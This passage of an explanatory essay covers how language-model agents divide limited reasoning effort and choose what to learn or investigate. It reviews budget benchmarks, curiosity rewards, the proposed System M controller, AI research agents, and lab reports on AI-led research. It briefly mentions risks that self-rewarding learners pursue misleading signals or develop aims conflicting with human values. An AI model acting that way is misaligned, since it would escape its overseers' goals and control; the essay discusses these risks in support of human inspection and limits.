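| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Reward minus cost | 50.1% | 171 | 50% |
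| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | STaR | 61.9% | 215 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Reward minus cost | 63.5% | 146 | 36% |

The last column shows how much shorter the chains were on questions that the original model could answer without reasoning. The smaller model learned to distribute its effort better. The larger one saved more tokens overall, but it cut its reasoning on easy and hard questions by about the same proportion, so it mainly learned to write less. Neither experiment covered agents. To use this reward for the billing agent, a developer would also need to set penalties for running tests and waiting for colleagues.

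### Several problems, one budget

None of these methods determines whether effort on one problem would be more useful on another. That choice matters when several jobs share the same allowance, which is increasingly common. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that more than 10% of the users of OpenAI's Codex manage at least three agents at once in a given week.

Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that language models cannot reason about how to divide limited effort among several problems. They cite *ROI-Reasoning*, in which Zhao and colleagues gave models three mathematics problems and a total limit of 1,024 or 512 tokens for answering them. The models saw all three problems in advance but had to answer them in order. In the harder version of the test, difficult problems tended to come first, so a model that used many tokens early might never reach the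 problems it could solve.

The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to start each problem by either estimating the length of its answer (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or over 512) or choosing to skip. Reinforcement learning then rewarded an answer only if it was correct and its length matched the estimate. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of three on the harder version.

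| Model | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.27 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Small model, untrained | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Small model, estimates without training | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Small model, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for correct answers only | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Small model, full method | 1.12 | 0.93 |

The untrained model used most of its tokens on the early problems, while the trained one saved more for later. But better allocation explains only part of the gain. With 4,096 tokens, when the limit hardly mattered, the trained model still solved about 38% of the problems and the untrained one about 22%, so training had also made it better at mathematics. With 512 tokens, the version trained only for correct answers did noticeably worse than the trained model, which is the clearest evidence that estimating token use helped.

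The study also offers limited support for a general conclusion about language models. It included only two large models, one of them from 2024, and let them write a tiny fraction of the text that reasoning models normally write.

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested 20 models on planning alone. Each model saw a set of problems and a token budget, then chose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to give each. The plan was scored against a record of the model's earlier attempts, so the model received no feedback. Scores fell substantially when the token allocations were enforced as limits. Models still budgeted poorly even when the set contained only problems they had solved before, so failing to recognise impossible problems was not their only difficulty. However, an allocation one token below the recorded length earns nothing, even if the same model might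 have needed fewer tokens on another attempt.

Conventional software can divide the tokens among questions instead. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) introduces CLEAR, a method that estimates how much each question would benefit from more tokens. A shadow price is what one more unit of a scarce resource would be worth. In the ten-unit example it is 8 points, so the agent should not use a unit anywhere that adds less. CLEAR gives no tokens to questions whose expected benefit is less than the tokens would be worth elsewhere, and it helped most when tokens were scarce.

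### Newer models under pressure

Wang and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. Each set had three problems that usually took little text to solve, two that took more, and one that took the most. Models had a limit on tokens when they worked without tools and a limit on actions when they worked as agents. The limit was 20% or 80% of what the same model used without one.

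The researchers also ran every problem separately, five times at each of several budgets. This gave them curves like those in the ten-unit example, which they used to calculate the best division in hindsight. For the six main models, the best division beat the model's own result in 71 of the 72 combinations of model, subject, way of working and budget, and tied it in the other.

That result makes the models look worse than they are, because the calculation used knowledge that no model had. With only five runs per budget, some of the problems it chose would also have looked solvable partly through luck. The researchers also found that an equal split would have beaten three of the six models when they worked without tools at 80% of their normal use. This comparison favored the equal split, because the researchers counted a problem as solved if any recorded attempt had succeeded within a sixth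 of the budget, whereas the model had only one chance.

Models that scored within two points of each other on a measure of general ability combining more than fifty benchmarks differed by up to 60.6 percentage points in the share of the best achievable score they lost, so general ability doesn't explain the losses. The longer prompt doesn't appear to explain them either. When two of the models were shown all six problems but asked to solve only one, their scores fell by just 1.1 points on average.

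The causes of failure also changed with the budget. At the 20% budget, when a model missed a problem it could have solved, it had most often used up the budget on other problems. At 80%, it had more often stopped after partial progress. A rule such as "think less" would help with the first kind of failure but make the second worse.

### Has reinforcement learning already taught this?

Reinforcement learning on long tasks might teach a model to manage its thinking, because an agent that wastes its token allowance fails the task and gets no reward. In a small example from Zhao's experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, under a shared limit of 1,024 tokens, raised the small model's score on the harder exam from 0.49 to 1.15. The model then did almost as well with difficult problems first as with easy ones first. With 512 tokens, a limit it hadn't trained with,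 it scored only half as much when the difficult problems came first, so it had not learned a general way to divide its budget.

Leading models train on far more varied tasks, so they may have learned something more general. Wang and colleagues' agents came closer to the best division than the same models without tools in 27 of 36 comparisons. Training on long tasks or the feedback that tools provide might explain this. But only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above 50% on a measure of how often models changed strategy sensibly in response to new evidence and the remaining budget. In a test of three agents with tight budgets, at least one simple fixed schedule beat the agent's own choices in six of nine cases. No schedule was best in every subject, so these results don't provide a rule that could replace the agent's judgement.

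The experiments also leave out much of the variety that Russell had in mind when he compared Lee Sedol with AlphaGo. In *R³-Bench*, every counted action uses one unit, whether it is a quick calculation or a long test. An agent can do well by dividing units among problems without learning when one kind of thinking is worth more than another.

A better test would compare the same model before and after training on long tasks. Researchers would measure how well each version solved single problems at different budgets, then how much of that ability it used when the problems shared a budget. If only the single-problem results improved, training would have made the model better at solving problems but not at managing its effort.

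They could then change how long actions take and which tools the agent has. If a test that used to take ten seconds now took ten minutes, the billing agent should read more code before running the test. If someone added a simulator new to the agent, the agent should try it, learn which jobs it helps with, and stop using it on the others. If a colleague in Kuwait took an hour to answer questions about dinars, the agent should ask early and work on something else while it waited.

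## Choosing what to learn or investigate next

An agent can divide its effort well among the jobs it receives and still learn little, because those jobs may involve little that is new to it. Suppose the billing company gives its agent a free afternoon each week to study whatever would help most with future work. Studying how the finance staff handle refunds may make next month's job on tax corrections easier, while practising yen invoices again will not. To choose well, the agent has to judge what it doesn't know and what it could learn, and its choice affects what it can build on later.

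### Asking useful questions

In active learning, the learner chooses which questions to ask. Suppose refunds above a certain limit need a manager's approval, and an agent knows only that the limit is between 0 and 1,000 dinars. It can submit test refunds and see which ones go through. If it starts at 500 dinars and always tries the middle of the remaining range, ten tests will locate the limit to within one dinar. If it picked amounts at random, it would need about 2,000 tests.

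The agent learns quickly because it always tests the amount it is least certain about. But uncertainty can also come from chance, and then more tests don't reduce it. Suppose the agent tests its predictions in three subjects, two weeks in a row.

| What the agent tries to predict | Error last week | Error this week | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a yen invoice is correct | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Whether a randomly generated order number is odd | 50% | 50% | 0 |
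| Whether the finance staff will reject a refund | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

Researchers often build curiosity into a machine by giving it an extra reward for reaching situations it can't yet predict. If the reward is simply the size of the prediction error, the agent will study random data, such as randomly assigned order numbers, forever, because its error never falls.

A better reward is learning progress, which for subject $i$ in week $t$ is

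$$\mathrm{LP}_i(t) = e_i(t-1) - e_i(t)$$

where $e_i(t)$ is the error. An agent that seeks progress studies refunds, and it moves on once the error there levels off. Infants may do something similar. Dupoux and colleagues cite research in which they preferred visual sequences of intermediate complexity to very simple or very complex ones.

Progress is harder to measure than error because it is the difference between two error measurements, and chance affects both. If the agent makes 100 predictions about order numbers each week, its error will appear to fall by ten percentage points or more by chance in roughly one week in twelve. With 1,000 predictions this would almost never happen, but the agent would spend more of its afternoon on tests.

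Another way to recognise noise is to train several models separately and see where they disagree. With enough examples, they would all predict a 50% chance that an order number is odd, so they would stop disagreeing even though they still made errors.

Both methods can overlook subjects that the agent isn't ready to learn. Its error on tax corrections, for example, might stay at 45% until it understands refunds. Until then, tax corrections seem about as unpredictable as order numbers, and an agent that dismissed them as noise would never return to them. The agent should therefore retest stalled subjects after learning something related.

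Learning progress also doesn't measure whether the knowledge is useful. An agent that memorised customers' phone numbers could make steady progress for months without becoming more useful. The value of computation does, in principle, account for usefulness, because it includes the effect on later decisions. But to estimate it, the agent would have to predict what a subject will help it learn before learning that subject. When DreamCoder learned to filter a list, nothing in that task indicated that filtering would later make sorting possible.

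### A controller for learning

Dupoux and colleagues propose an architecture in which a controller, System M, would choose both what to learn from and how. It would direct two learning systems and a memory of past experiences. System A learns by observation, for example by predicting what comes next in a video. System B learns by acting and receiving rewards.

System M would receive a small set of summary signals, such as confidence, prediction error, novelty and learning progress, and would not process the images or movements themselves. Built-in detectors would alert it to important events, such as a person looking straight at the agent or an object approaching fast. In a robot, it would also receive signals about the body, such as energy level.

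System M would open and close connections between the other parts. It could choose which input to learn from, set an internal reward, and switch each system between learning and using what it has learned. For example, a robot that kept failing to open a drawer might stop trying and watch a person do it. Once its predictions of the person's movements stopped improving, it would try the drawer again. To imitate sleep, System M would disconnect the sensors and motors and have both systems learn from stored experiences.

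Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M itself should not learn during the agent's lifetime. A process modelled on evolution would design it in advance by searching for the settings $\phi$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(A_0{:}A_K,\; B_0{:}B_K)$$

where $A_0{:}A_K$ and $B_0{:}B_K$ are the successive states of the two learning systems over a life of $K$ steps. The settings determine the starting states, $A_0$ and $B_0$, and the fixed controller. $\mathcal{L}$ scores the whole life, with lower values for better ones. People would write this score and supply the environments, and System M would take over the choices that engineers now make about data and training.

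The search would take a huge amount of computation because each simulated lifetime provides only one score. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of lifetimes, each with millions of data points. Even if a lifetime took one minute to simulate, a million would take one machine almost two years. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting with simple, predictable environments and gradually making them more varied.

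Nobody has built the complete system, but researchers have built parts of it, including a 2017 controller that decided how much a program should simulate before acting, and methods that replay surprising experiences more often. This work shows that a machine can make some of the choices, but not that one controller could coordinate them all, or that a controller designed in simulation would work elsewhere. Dupoux and colleagues propose testing whether System M switches efficiently between ways of learning when its environment changes. They think fully autonomous learning across many fields is probably decades away.

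They also warn that internal rewards can mislead a learner. Animals sometimes become addicted because they pursue signals that no longer match what is good for them, and a machine that rewarded itself for novelty or progress might have similar problems. They suggest that people should be able to inspect and restrict System M.

### Should an agent change how it learns?

An agent with System M could choose what to learn, but it could never change the rules it used to choose. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, argue that lasting improvement in many fields requires an agent to change these rules. The agent would need to know its own abilities, what different tasks require and the strengths of different ways of learning. It would use this knowledge to plan its learning, then evaluate the results and revise the plan.

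They give two reasons why a loop fixed by designers eventually fails. First, the agent meets new kinds of work. STaR, for example, trains a model on reasoning that led to a known correct answer, so it needs another source of feedback when nobody has the answers. Second, the agent outgrows the loop. If the billing company's harness makes its agent write a new note after every job, the notes may help a lot in the first month. By the sixth month, the agent might learn more by reorganising its existing notes, but the harness would still make it write new ones.

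Liu and van der Schaar support their argument with Voyager, which chose its own next tasks in Minecraft and did better than a version that followed an expert-designed curriculum. They also cite Generative Agents, in which simulated characters in a small virtual world reflected on their experiences, and their conclusions affected their later plans. For instance, a character might notice a new interest in academic research and start to pursue it.

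The Voyager comparison is good evidence for letting an agent choose its tasks, at least in Minecraft, but it didn't test letting an agent revise how it learns, since Voyager always learned by writing and storing programs. The characters in Generative Agents were meant to behave like people, not to become better at solving problems. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that few, if any, systems adapt how they learn, and that the benefits still need systematic study.

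The best reply is that every learner has to start with some fixed rules. If an agent revises its study methods, it needs a way to judge whether the revision helped, and its designers have to supply at least the first version of that test. Liu and van der Schaar accept this and care only about who makes the decisions while the agent is learning. But if some fixed rules are unavoidable, a broad enough set might be all an agent needs. Dupoux and colleagues make this case for System M, arguing that a fixed controller could still let an agent learn from instruction by directing its attention to people who are trying to teach it.

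Giving the agent control also doesn't help if its judgement is the problem. Liu and van der Schaar, as evidence that fixed loops fail, cite work on models whose ability to solve tasks had outgrown their ability to evaluate their own answers. Such a model would have the same trouble evaluating its study methods. If one method were 5 points better than another, but the agent's estimate of each were typically wrong by 10 points, the agent would choose the worse method about 36% of the time.

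Liu and van der Schaar don't recommend complete autonomy either. They warn that an agent left alone could get stuck in unproductive loops or develop aims that conflict with human values. They suggest that people could set the goals and limits and let the agent manage its learning within them, or hand over more decisions as the agent proves trustworthy. The practical disagreement is therefore about which decisions to hand over and on what evidence.

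Researchers could get some of that evidence by letting an agent choose its study topics and then giving the same list to a second agent with different weaknesses. If the list helped the first agent more, its choices would reflect knowledge of its gaps. If the list helped both equally, the first agent might only have known which topics are generally useful.

### Agents with an open research question

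Research is a demanding test of such choices because nobody can tell the investigator which experiment will settle the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character.

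Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, web access, and processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

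Many of the problems came from poor choices about what to investigate. The agent working on personas had planned to spend 42 hours exploring three methods. After five hours, it had tried one, seen some basic positive results and dropped the other two. The agent working on tables settled on its main conclusion 40 hours earlier than planned. Both tended to start with their most ambitious idea, test it on a small or artificial dataset, and abandon it when the test failed, so they ended up with their weakest ideas.

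A small calculation shows why one failed test is often a poor reason to give up. Suppose an idea has a 40% chance of being right. A small experiment would support it 30% of the time if it is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is still

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.95} \approx 33\%.$$

If a larger experiment would support a correct idea 90% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance that the idea is correct to about 7%. The agents could have run larger experiments, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

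The agents also responded poorly to criticism. They could have other AI systems review their drafts, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to change the design of the research. In Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring seems to have worked better than control. But since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the reviewing agent would have recognised a good one.

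The agents were better at coming up with ideas than at pursuing them. Their first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' early approaches, and the reviewers found a few minor results interesting. However, the evidence covers only two questions. The reviewers had also already answered those questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. They had not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5.

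### Who sets the agenda at AI companies

In these experiments, people had already chosen the question. AI companies report a similar division of work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

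In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the agents' output. That share is a poor measure of their influence, because an agent can recommend abandoning a project in one sentence but may need thousands of lines to write a program. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence.

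Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at the "led" level, Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude could therefore lead 100% of the work without choosing a problem. The next level requires an AI system to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic said Claude had not reached that level in any area it measured.

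The 26% figure is also Anthropic's own estimate, based on Slack messages and other internal records, and it is too high if the method overrates Claude's part in the work. The increase since February is more informative if Anthropic rated both months the same way. Outside evaluators with access to the same records could check this.

Models seem to be getting better at smaller research decisions. According to a gentic.news summary of a report Anthropic published in June 2026, Anthropic compared the next steps that models and people chose during research sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026. The summary still lists choosing which problems matter and recognising dead ends among people's advantages. Skill at choosing next steps doesn't guarantee skill at choosing problems, which may commit a researcher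 to a year's work rather than an afternoon's.

### 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They appear to come from the work Russell described as solving 400 of the 4,000 most important problems in mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and published the results the company considered significant. People therefore chose the problems and decided which results to publish, while the model worked out the mathematics.

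Some of OpenAI's AI-generated math manuscripts build on others. OpenAI grouped them into 372 families, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. But the model may have worked out a theorem and its consequences in a single attempt, without learning anything it could use on the next problem. Most results came from one fixed procedure that used, on average, about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI could test for cumulative learning by comparing the model's results on new problems with and without access to the earlier manuscripts.

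Mistakes can also spread between connected manuscripts. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error in one had undermined two others that depended on it. The company revised 14 more, and a representative said about half of the results had appeared without full verification. Many of the others had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* points out that mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance. By mid-October, few of the claims had received such independent scrutiny.

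Whether other mathematicians can build on the work is a separate question. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), OpenAI says that an earlier result by one of its models had already inspired new research. In May, the model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart.

Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Missing citations are unfair to the earlier mathematicians and make it harder for readers to tell which ideas are new.

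Some of the October manuscripts may be too hard to read to be of much use. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved and tried to read the paper. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". If the proof is correct, he can still cite the theorem, but he can't take a method from it to try on his next problem.
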